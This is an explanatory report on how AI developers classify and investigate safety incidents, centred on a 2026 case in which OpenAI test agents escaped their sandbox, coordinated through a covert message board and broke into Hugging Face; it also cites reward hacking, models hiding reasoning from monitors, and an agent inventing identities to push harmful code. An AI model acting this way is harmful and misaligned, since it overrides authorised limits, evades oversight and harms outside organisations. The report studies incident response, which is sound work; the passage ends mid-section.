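# How AI developers classify, investigate and close safety incidents

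## What do the basic terms of incident response mean?

Incident response is the work an organisation does to detect a problem in its computer systems, limit the damage, find the cause and fix it. Security teams developed the practice to deal with break-ins. Companies that develop large AI models now also need it for events in which the model itself causes damage or does something nobody authorised. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside its authorised limits. Laws and company policies define the term more narrowly, and their definitions differ.

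One such event became public in August 2026. OpenAI's models were taking a "capture the flag" test with Irregular, an outside cybersecurity firm. The test required them to find information hidden in a simulated environment. According to Business Standard's *AI goes rogue*, the models used a misconfiguration in that environment to connect to the internet and hacked a real institution's website. OpenAI did not identify the institution. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations in the same evaluation. Irregular declined to comment.

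A developer in OpenAI's position has to decide several things, some of them before the facts are in:

- whether the event is an incident at all, or only a test turning up what tests exist to turn up
- how severe it is, and whom to call
- what to stop: this test, all testing with Irregular, or all use of the model
- when to tell the institution, and when to tell the public
- why it happened
- who repairs what, given that an outside firm took part in the test
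- when the matter is finished and testing can start again

Each of these needs someone who holds the decision right, the recognised authority to take a given step, such as pausing a training run or approving a restart.

### How developers train and test models

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers usually want to observe dangerous abilities without causing harm, so they run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Configuration mistakes can weaken the isolation, and some testers loosen it on purpose. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic internet access in its own tests and switched off certain safety filters.

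In tests like these, the model generally works as an agent, meaning it acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Scaffolding is the code that connects the model to those tools and passes the results back. A run is one attempt at a task.

A training run is the long process in which a developer adjusts a model's internal parameters. The developer saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. Checkpoints matter after an incident because the copy that misbehaved may differ from the one customers use, and because the developer can go back to an earlier copy. Training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score, and the developer's software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agents use tools during this stage too, so an incident can happen in training as well as in an evaluation.

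A model that is scored on a task may engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent that planned to cheat an evaluation by skipping the unit tests, the small checks that show whether code works. Researchers could see the plan in the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before or while it acts. This text is often the most direct evidence monitors and investigators have of why an agent took a step. But the paper also cites a finding that models can learn to hide bad behaviour when developers penalise them for reasoning about reward hacking. After such training, a chain of thought with no sign of cheating is weaker evidence that the model did not cheat.

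### The NIST sequence

The standard reference for the order of work is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its second revision, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012), divides the work into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The last three phases, which follow an incident, can be split into six steps: detection, triage, containment, removal of the cause, recovery and review.

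Detection depends on distinguishing incidents from other events. An event is anything observable in a system, such as a user sending an email. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. Cichonski and colleagues define an incident as a violation of an organisation's security policies, acceptable use policies or standard security practices, or an imminent threat of one. An organisation may record millions of possible signs of incidents in a day, so software sorts them first and people review what remains. In the Irregular test, an unexpected connection from the test environment to the internet would have been one such sign.

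Triage is the first judgement people make about a possible incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the third revision (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), describes it as a preliminary review in which staff verify that an incident has occurred, then estimate its severity and urgency. Both revisions advise against handling incidents on a first-come, first-served basis. Cichonski and colleagues advise teams to weigh the effects on the organisation's services and information, and the effort needed to recover.

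The number of incidents alone forces AI developers to triage. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. Asianet Newsable explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* that companies can conduct hundreds of thousands of model runs, so even a small percentage of bad runs is a large number. For instance, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, a rate that would produce 3,000 attempts in 200,000 runs. But Anthropic had built those tests so that the model could not finish the task without escaping, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Such totals also can't be used to compare companies. Cichonski and colleagues warned in 2012 that incident counts are generally of no value for that purpose, because each organisation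 defines "incident" for itself.

Containment means stopping an incident from continuing or spreading, before anyone knows its cause. Staff might shut a system down, disconnect it from a network or disable some of its functions. In the Irregular test, containment would mean ending the runs and cutting the environment's connection to the internet. Containment can also cause damage. Cichonski and colleagues describe a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine and overwrites the disk if the contact fails because a responder has disconnected the infected computer from the network.

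Eradication is NIST's term for removing the cause of an incident. Staff delete malicious software, disable compromised accounts and fix every weakness the attacker used. If they find more affected machines, they return to detection for those. During recovery, they restore systems to normal operation, confirm that they work, and often add monitoring because attackers tend to come back. The last stage is review, which includes a follow-up report and a "lessons learned" meeting. Cichonski and colleagues make the meeting mandatory for major incidents and recommend holding it within several days of the incident's end. They also say that learning and improving is the part of incident response that organisations most often omit.

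NIST (2025) announced Revision 3, a full rewrite, on 3 April of that year. Nelson and colleagues explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and response and recovery usually took a day or two. A separate team could therefore work through the cycle and feed its lessons back at the end. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months, so the new revision replaces the four phases with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. Govern, identify and protect cover preparation, while detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself. Lessons now go to the people who need them as soon as they are identified, instead of waiting for the closing review.

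In the rewrite, NIST also dropped most of the practical instruction, including a nine-step checklist for handlers, because it judged that the details change too fast for a fixed document. The new version is largely a table of outcomes an organisation should achieve, with recommendations beside them. One recommendation is that organisations consider other kinds of risk, including AI risk, when making decisions about incidents. Revision 2 no longer has official standing, but it still explains more plainly what to do and in what order, and NIST lets each organisation use whichever life cycle suits it.

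### Severity, cause and closure

Six terms come up at almost every step of incident response. The right-hand column below is only illustrative, because Business Standard reports neither a severity tier nor a root cause for the Irregular case.

| Term | Meaning | Applied to the Irregular test |
|---|---|---|
| Severity tier | A rank that fixes whom staff call, how fast, and with what powers | A hacked website would put the case above a run that only reached the internet |
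| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The models get online, and a tester ends the run before they attack anything |
| Root cause | A condition that produced the incident and whose removal would prevent its recurrence | Perhaps the misconfiguration, perhaps something in the models' training |
| Contributing factor | A condition that made the incident more likely or worse without being sufficient alone | A task that set the models hunting for hidden information |
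| Corrective action | A change meant to stop the same kind of incident from recurring | Irregular closes the route to the internet and checks its other environments for the same fault |
| Closure | The decision that an incident needs no further work, ideally after a check that the corrective actions worked | OpenAI repeats the test in the repaired environment, finds no way out, and ends the inquiry |

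An escalation trigger is a defined observation that obliges staff to pass an event to a higher tier or another team. Traffic from a sandbox to an outside address could be one. Nelson and colleagues distinguish "escalation", which means adding resources or changing time frames, from "elevation", which means bringing in more senior managers. A disclosure track is a separate category that sets how soon the developer publishes an incident. Severity doesn't determine the track, since a mild incident may teach outsiders a good deal and a severe one may have to wait until the victim has repaired its systems. Few incidents reach the public individually. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers a disclosure of six in September 2026, the same month as the reports of tens of thousands under investigation.

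The definition of a near miss needs a lower limit, or every flaw would count as one. Wei and Heim (2025) set this limit in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* by distinguishing four stages: hazard, situation, near miss and harm event. A hazard is a condition of the system, and a situation arises when that condition meets an outside environment. Only a situation can lead to a near miss or a harm event, and only those two count as incidents. Under this scheme, a misconfigured sandbox with nothing running in it is a hazard.

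A real near miss occurred during the UK institute's tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to an open-source software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to get the code approved. A human maintainer caught the attempt and refused the code. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in its tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The agents' unauthorised actions listed in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) include an attempt to trick a human into running malicious code.

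Root-cause analysis examines the conditions that led to an incident, though the singular "root cause" can mislead by suggesting there is only one. Ezell and colleagues describe an AI agent's incident as the result of a sequence of causes of three kinds. System factors are choices in training and design. Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and they come last, closest to the incident. These categories can overlap. A badly specified reward, for example, can count as a system factor or a contextual one, and Ezell and colleagues would have the analyst choose whichever label helps identify a useful fix.

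Their example of an incident that is hard to attribute to a single cause is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. If so, no single change was the root cause, and a corrective action aimed at only one of them might have looked sufficient when it wasn't.

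### Four kinds of event

A security breach is unauthorised access to systems or data, usually by an outside attacker or an insider. NIST's guidance is mainly about this kind of incident. Nelson and colleagues give seven examples of incidents in it, all caused by an attacker. AI products give attackers new ways to gain access. Ezell and colleagues describe an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which testers playing the attacker hid instructions in an email, a technique called prompt injection, and extracted a user's sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

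Customer misuse means that someone with legitimate access uses the model to do harm. Cichonski and colleagues had a category called "improper usage" for authorised users who break the rules, though they were thinking of an organisation's own staff. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million scam carried out with the help of general-purpose AI.

An ordinary software fault lies in the code or services around the model. Ezell and colleagues imagine a programming agent that fails to correct a bug because its scaffolding does not show it all the error messages. The model in this example may be working normally.

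A misalignment incident is an event in which a model acted against its intended goals, instructions or limits, whether or not it breached any system. Older incident response methods make the least provision for such events. In a case described by Ezell and colleagues, a user gave an agent access to their computer, and the agent made unintended changes that left it unusable. Such cases can be hard to classify from the outside. Wei and Heim list an AI system that "accidentally" deleted all of a company's code, which could mean that a tool was faulty or that a model ignored an instruction.

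One event can belong to several of these kinds, and the Irregular case belongs to all of them except customer misuse. For the institution that owned the website, it was a security breach, with OpenAI's models as the outside attacker. It was a software fault because a misconfiguration made it possible. It was misbehaviour because the models were supposed to stay inside a simulation, and that label holds even if they could not tell the real website from the simulated targets. Business Standard does not report whether they could, which matters for finding the cause. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was also both a breach and misbehaviour. In that intrusion, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw and stolen credentials.

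Both of those cases involved an exploited weakness, meaning a software flaw, misconfiguration or stolen credential without which the event could not have happened. The GitHub attempt, as the institute described it, involved no such weakness, because the testers had given Mythos 5 its internet access and open-source projects commonly accept proposed changes from strangers. An investigator looking for a broken control would not have found one, even though the model had invented people to vouch for harmful code.

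## How did OpenAI handle the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion?

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs three times before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents using such a board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and began repairing the service the agents had broken into. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and the agents got into Hugging Face's systems four days later.

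Nearly all the evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI itself, mainly from the technical report it published on 26 August 2026 and a shorter post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders reviewed only part of the case. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days and studied the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July and leaves OpenAI's investigation process out of scope. It is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it can't confirm why staff decided as they did.

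### May: the message board

The agents wrote to one another through Artifactory, a software package repository made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents without internet access could install software. On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online, which it could not fetch. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there in the process. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day other agents began to find notes like this, and later they added their own.

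At this stage the agents had not exploited a weakness. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for installing packages, which also let them write messages. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, partly using information from the message board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload used credentials that were already exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this second activity to the July intrusion.

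Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the board, along with instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told, and it does not report any classification, severity tier or halt. Unauthorised internet access was already a safety incident in the broad sense, even if it did no harm. Perhaps the team took it for ordinary cheating. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem in training that it constantly finds and patches, and a researcher who sees it regularly may not think to report it to security.

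The board stayed in use until early July. While it was open, OpenAI kept training new models, including the internal research model that later led the intrusion. An outage log could not have shown this effect of inaction.

### 27 June: the alert

On 26 June, agents in a test called ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to Artifactory, and created accounts that would preserve that access. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block risky hacking in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

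The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network respond. Responders investigated and linked the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI left it running.

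OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. The responders may have taken the port sweep for normal test behaviour, since the test is meant to find out whether a model can hack. But that poorly explains the other activity they found, in which agents exchanged messages and moved through shared infrastructure. The test did not call for either, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox.

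It is also unclear who had the authority to decide on a stop. OpenAI writes that staff "advised" that a stop was unnecessary, but does not say who received the advice or whether anyone with authority over the evaluation made a decision. Short of a full stop, OpenAI could have withdrawn the shared credential, as it did after the outage, or searched other runs for the same pattern. It does not report doing either before 5 July.

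The responders also seem to have missed the most serious problem, which was that the agents had obtained administrator access the evening before the alert. OpenAI first mentions responders finding the unauthorised account in its description of 5 July. In the meantime, the agents had installed their own scripts in Artifactory, where they could run commands from 29 June.

### 4 to 7 July: the outage, the repairs and the restart

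Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and took it down. Monitoring systems raised an alert on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders found the unauthorised account, the agents' scripts and several changed settings, and concluded that someone had compromised Artifactory at administrator level. They then opened a security incident, the first formal classification that OpenAI reports for any of these events.

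OpenAI responded quickly to the compromise itself. On 5 July staff took the Artifactory service offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. They removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests that agents could make. The rebuilt service was online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

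This response followed the NIST order of containment, removal of the cause and recovery, and would have been fairly sound against a human attacker. But that order assumes the attacker comes from outside and can be kept out by closing the hole and cancelling the credentials. OpenAI was launching these agents itself. When it resumed the tests, it again gave agents access to the repaired service, with the same kind of task and the same reasons to look for a way around the restrictions. The repairs OpenAI lists for 5 and 6 July all concern Artifactory or access to it, not the models, the tasks or the monitoring of the agents' reasoning.

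OpenAI says in its technical report that the existence of the message board, and the significance of agents communicating through it, "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response at the time. But an internal team had seen the board in late May, and OpenAI's responders had described it on 27 June, eight days before the incident opened. The information did not reach the people who needed it to judge whether a restart was safe. OpenAI does not explain why in either document, but says it is still reviewing the "process and operating practices" that shaped the response.

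Early press accounts make the July repairs sound more deliberate than this. OpenAI researchers described the case on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Axios reported from the talk that OpenAI cleared the message board and patched the flaw, and Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the agents brought the board back after engineers shut it down. In its post three weeks later, OpenAI wrote that rebuilding Artifactory had the "side effect" of clearing the board. If OpenAI's post is right, nobody decided to end the agents' communication, so nobody had a reason to check whether it had started again.

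### 8 to 29 July: the intrusion and the shutdowns

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about a day after the restart, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. By that afternoon they had a new message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym experiments that began that day, with more sets on 10 and 11 July. Roughly 1,200 of them used the board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI used software to monitor the chain of thought in many of its training runs, but did not run it on these evaluations.

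On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July agents used this kind of access, together with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to extract secrets and then run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from having access to a single server process to having administrator-level control in several groups of servers. By the end of 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories.

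OpenAI reports no alert while this was happening. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after agents had turned from Hugging Face back to OpenAI's own infrastructure. A monitoring tool detected unusual use of accounts connected to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had taken full control of one of the machines running Artifactory and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool.

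Responders found the link to Hugging Face the next day, when they discovered the company's credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its models were probably involved, and said so publicly on 21 July.

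This time OpenAI stopped the models as well as repairing the systems, though it did so in stages:

- On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running at all, and cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory and, initially, from all outbound network access.
- By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the internal research model's family, and OpenAI had locked down the models' weights.
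- On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which staff had overlooked because it carried little traffic.

The last entry means the shutdown reported on 23 July was incomplete. A developer can stop a model quickly only if it knows where every copy is running, and OpenAI evidently did not know.

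The table gives the main intervals. OpenAI dates the late-May sighting only to "around" 26 May, so the figures that depend on it are approximate.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the message board, 12 May | Internal team sees the board, about 26 May | About 14 days |
| Internal team sees the board, about 26 May | OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | About 40 days |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | 8 days |
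| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | First compromise of Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | 14 days |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | Tests resume, 7 July | 2 days |
| Tests resume, 7 July | Agents regain internet access, 8 July | About 1 day |
| Tests resume, 7 July | First compromise of Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | 4 days |
| First compromise of Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | Alert about OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | 8 days |
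| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, 16 July | OpenAI links it to its own agents, 20 July | 4 days |
| Alert, 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping runs, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Alert, 19 July | Shutdown of the overlooked checkpoint, 29 July | 10 days |

OpenAI took 40 days to go from the first sighting to the first formal incident, by far the longest delay. Once it had classified something as an incident, it acted within hours or days.

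### The dispute over the missed warnings

In the technical report, OpenAI writes that with the benefit of hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the post of the same day, it writes "should have" instead and accepts that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. OpenAI therefore concedes more than its phrase about hindsight suggests. The remaining dispute is over how much employees could reasonably have understood at the time.

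The argument that the warnings are clear only in hindsight has some merit. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation, so the responders had no precedent. The first messages on the board were requests for missing files, and probing is normal for agents in a hacking test. OpenAI also argues that this kind of behaviour does not fit neatly under either safety or security, which would help explain why neither the safety group nor the security group took charge of it.

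Critics read the same timeline as a failure of incident response. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), published by the security advisory firm IANS, Jake Williams argues that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but still did not add the monitoring needed to catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit sees many failures and missing controls in OpenAI's account. Both are judging from the published report and cannot know what information the responders had at the time.

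Even so, Williams' point is hard to answer, because it does not depend on anyone foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken administrator control of a service and kept it for days. Extra monitoring after a recovery is ordinary practice with human attackers. The restart of 7 July looks like the least defensible of the three decisions. The tests had already stopped, the compromise was certain, and waiting for an explanation of the agents' behaviour would only have delayed the restart. Staff had less evidence when they made the earlier decisions in late May and on 27 June.

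The advice to let an evaluation run dates from 27 June. OpenAI reports no decision of any kind for late May, which may be worse than deciding to let the evaluation run. Some criticism conflates the two dates. Constantin (2026), for example, writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* keeps the dates separate and concludes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

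A missed warning calls for better detection, while a warning that staff saw but did not act on calls for clearer rules about who must be told and who can stop a run. OpenAI's first detailed account suggested that detection had failed. In *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, Eastland reported from the Black Hat talk that the message boards had gone undetected and that the July outage led OpenAI to discover what the agents were doing. The company did not disclose the late-May sighting or the 27 June alert until 26 August.

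Better detection would have helped only if the people who received the alerts had stopped the agents. OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but responders already had an alert about the message board 14 days before the breach. This is presumably why OpenAI now also expects responders to pause activity they can't quickly clear.

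The same doubt applies to the view of Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, who thinks that catching earlier probing of Hugging Face could have prevented the July intrusion. He told Reuters, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, that agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts by 13 May and used them to send odd files to the company's servers, apparently to test for ways in. Two outside experts agreed that the activity matched OpenAI's agents, though the researchers found no evidence that the probing led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. If someone at OpenAI had noticed the probing in May, it is far from certain that they would have treated it differently from the internet access their colleagues noticed two weeks later.

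Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a late September New York Times investigation syndicated in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, and the employees say no new safeguards followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and recognises a need to move faster on security. The emails concerned monitoring in general, so they do not explain why word of the message board did not reach the leaders of the July response. They are some evidence that the gap was visible before the intrusion, at least to the executives who received them.

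OpenAI's timeline may also leave out some warnings. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found a second message board on a largely dormant German programming wiki. OpenAI's agents had used the board for roughly two months. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

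## Which events count as safety incidents?

A developer has to report an event to the authorities only if a law, or a code it has signed, defines that event as an incident. Two of the main definitions come from American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A third is in the European Union's AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice supplements the Act for companies that make general-purpose models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a fourth, non-binding definition to help governments use the same terms.

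All four definitions are narrower than the broad sense of "safety incident". The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is an incident under the OECD's wording and probably reportable under the EU code, but it may not qualify under California's definition.

| Text | Harm needed | Near misses | Internal tests | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm; none for some kinds of deception by a model | Only if the model deceived its developer | Count, except deception in a test designed to elicit it | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
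| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, or serious harm of several kinds; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Not reportable on their own | The code covers a model's whole lifecycle | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| OECD | Any actual harm of the listed kinds | Count as "hazards" | Count, because harm during development counts | None |

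### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier" models, meaning those whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their alteration or removal, if death or bodily injury results
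- actual harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

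According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, late amendments narrowed the clauses on weights and loss of control by requiring death or bodily injury. Without that requirement, losing control of a model would have been reportable in itself. The act's whistleblower protections still use a wider definition, which also includes theft of weights that causes only property damage. This definition affects which employees are protected, since the act covers staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not extend the duty to report.

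Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. An event must satisfy every part of it:

- The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". Openly breaking a rule is not enough, and neither is deceiving a user or a stranger.
- It does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place.
- This happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
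- The deception occurs "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The act gives no baseline for the increase.

The evaluation exception covers only tests designed to provoke deception that undermines the developer's controls, because that is what "this behavior" refers to. Without the exception, testers would have to report every time they provoked such deception. A test of some other ability falls outside the exception, even if the model deceives its developer during the test. The act also does not limit incidents to models on sale, and California's reporting form must ask whether the incident involved internal use.

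Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to report. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in January 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether a company reported a particular event.

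New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same four clauses in nearly the same words. The bill rewrote the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

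The important difference between the California and New York laws is when the reporting deadline starts to run. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers a critical safety incident. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) presents New York's rule as a concession that legislators won from Hochul, who had proposed 15 days and a duty to report only definite incidents. If only definite incidents must be reported, a company that investigates slowly can report late. OpenAI took about 40 days from first seeing its agents' message board to declaring a formal incident, and a "reasonable belief" rule makes such a delay harder to justify.

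### The European Union

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result. An AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving it, must lead to at least one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

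This threshold is much lower than California's for catastrophic harm. One serious injury meets it, as does serious property damage far below $1 billion, even if the harm is only indirectly linked to the AI system.

In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on reporting, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, which come under Article 73. The guidance expressly excludes Article 55, which covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The details for these providers are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, though *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance.

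The code gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other kinds of serious harm. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The drafters may have set a shorter deadline for cyberattacks than for deaths because an attack can still be spreading.

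The first report covers the facts and the company's response, and the root-cause analysis can follow. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then has 60 days to file a final report. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

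The cybersecurity category is not among the four outcomes in Article 3(49), and under the code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A cyberattack that copies data without damaging anything could therefore fall under the code's five-day deadline without clearly being a "serious incident" under the Act. In *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*, the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

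A company does not have to report a near miss separately, but its report on a serious incident must include any patterns connected with the incident, which can mean including data on near misses. A near miss can also be grounds for updating the Model Report, the document in which a company explains to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The company must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of approving it internally. The AI Office can learn of a near miss this way, though the company first has time to reassess the model.

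### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards under these definitions, whereas Wei and Heim count them as incidents.

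The OECD's list of harms resembles the EU's, but the harm does not have to be serious for an event to count as an ordinary incident. Property harm includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. Harm can also occur before a system's release. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer that infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information.

Perset and Aranda define two categories more severe than an ordinary incident. Their definition of a "serious AI incident" closely follows the EU's, and an "AI disaster" disrupts a whole community or society, possibly beyond its capacity to cope. Small incidents can also add up to a serious one. The scheme draws on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Each government decides which categories to regulate.

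Even the hazard category leaves out some behavior that a safety team would want to know about. An agent that ignores an instruction in a way that could not plausibly hurt anyone has caused neither an incident nor a hazard, but the same tendency may matter a great deal once the agent has more access.

### OpenAI's published procedure

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in a version from May 2026, does this in section 2.6. The section summarises an internal document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and mentions a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. The process runs as follows:

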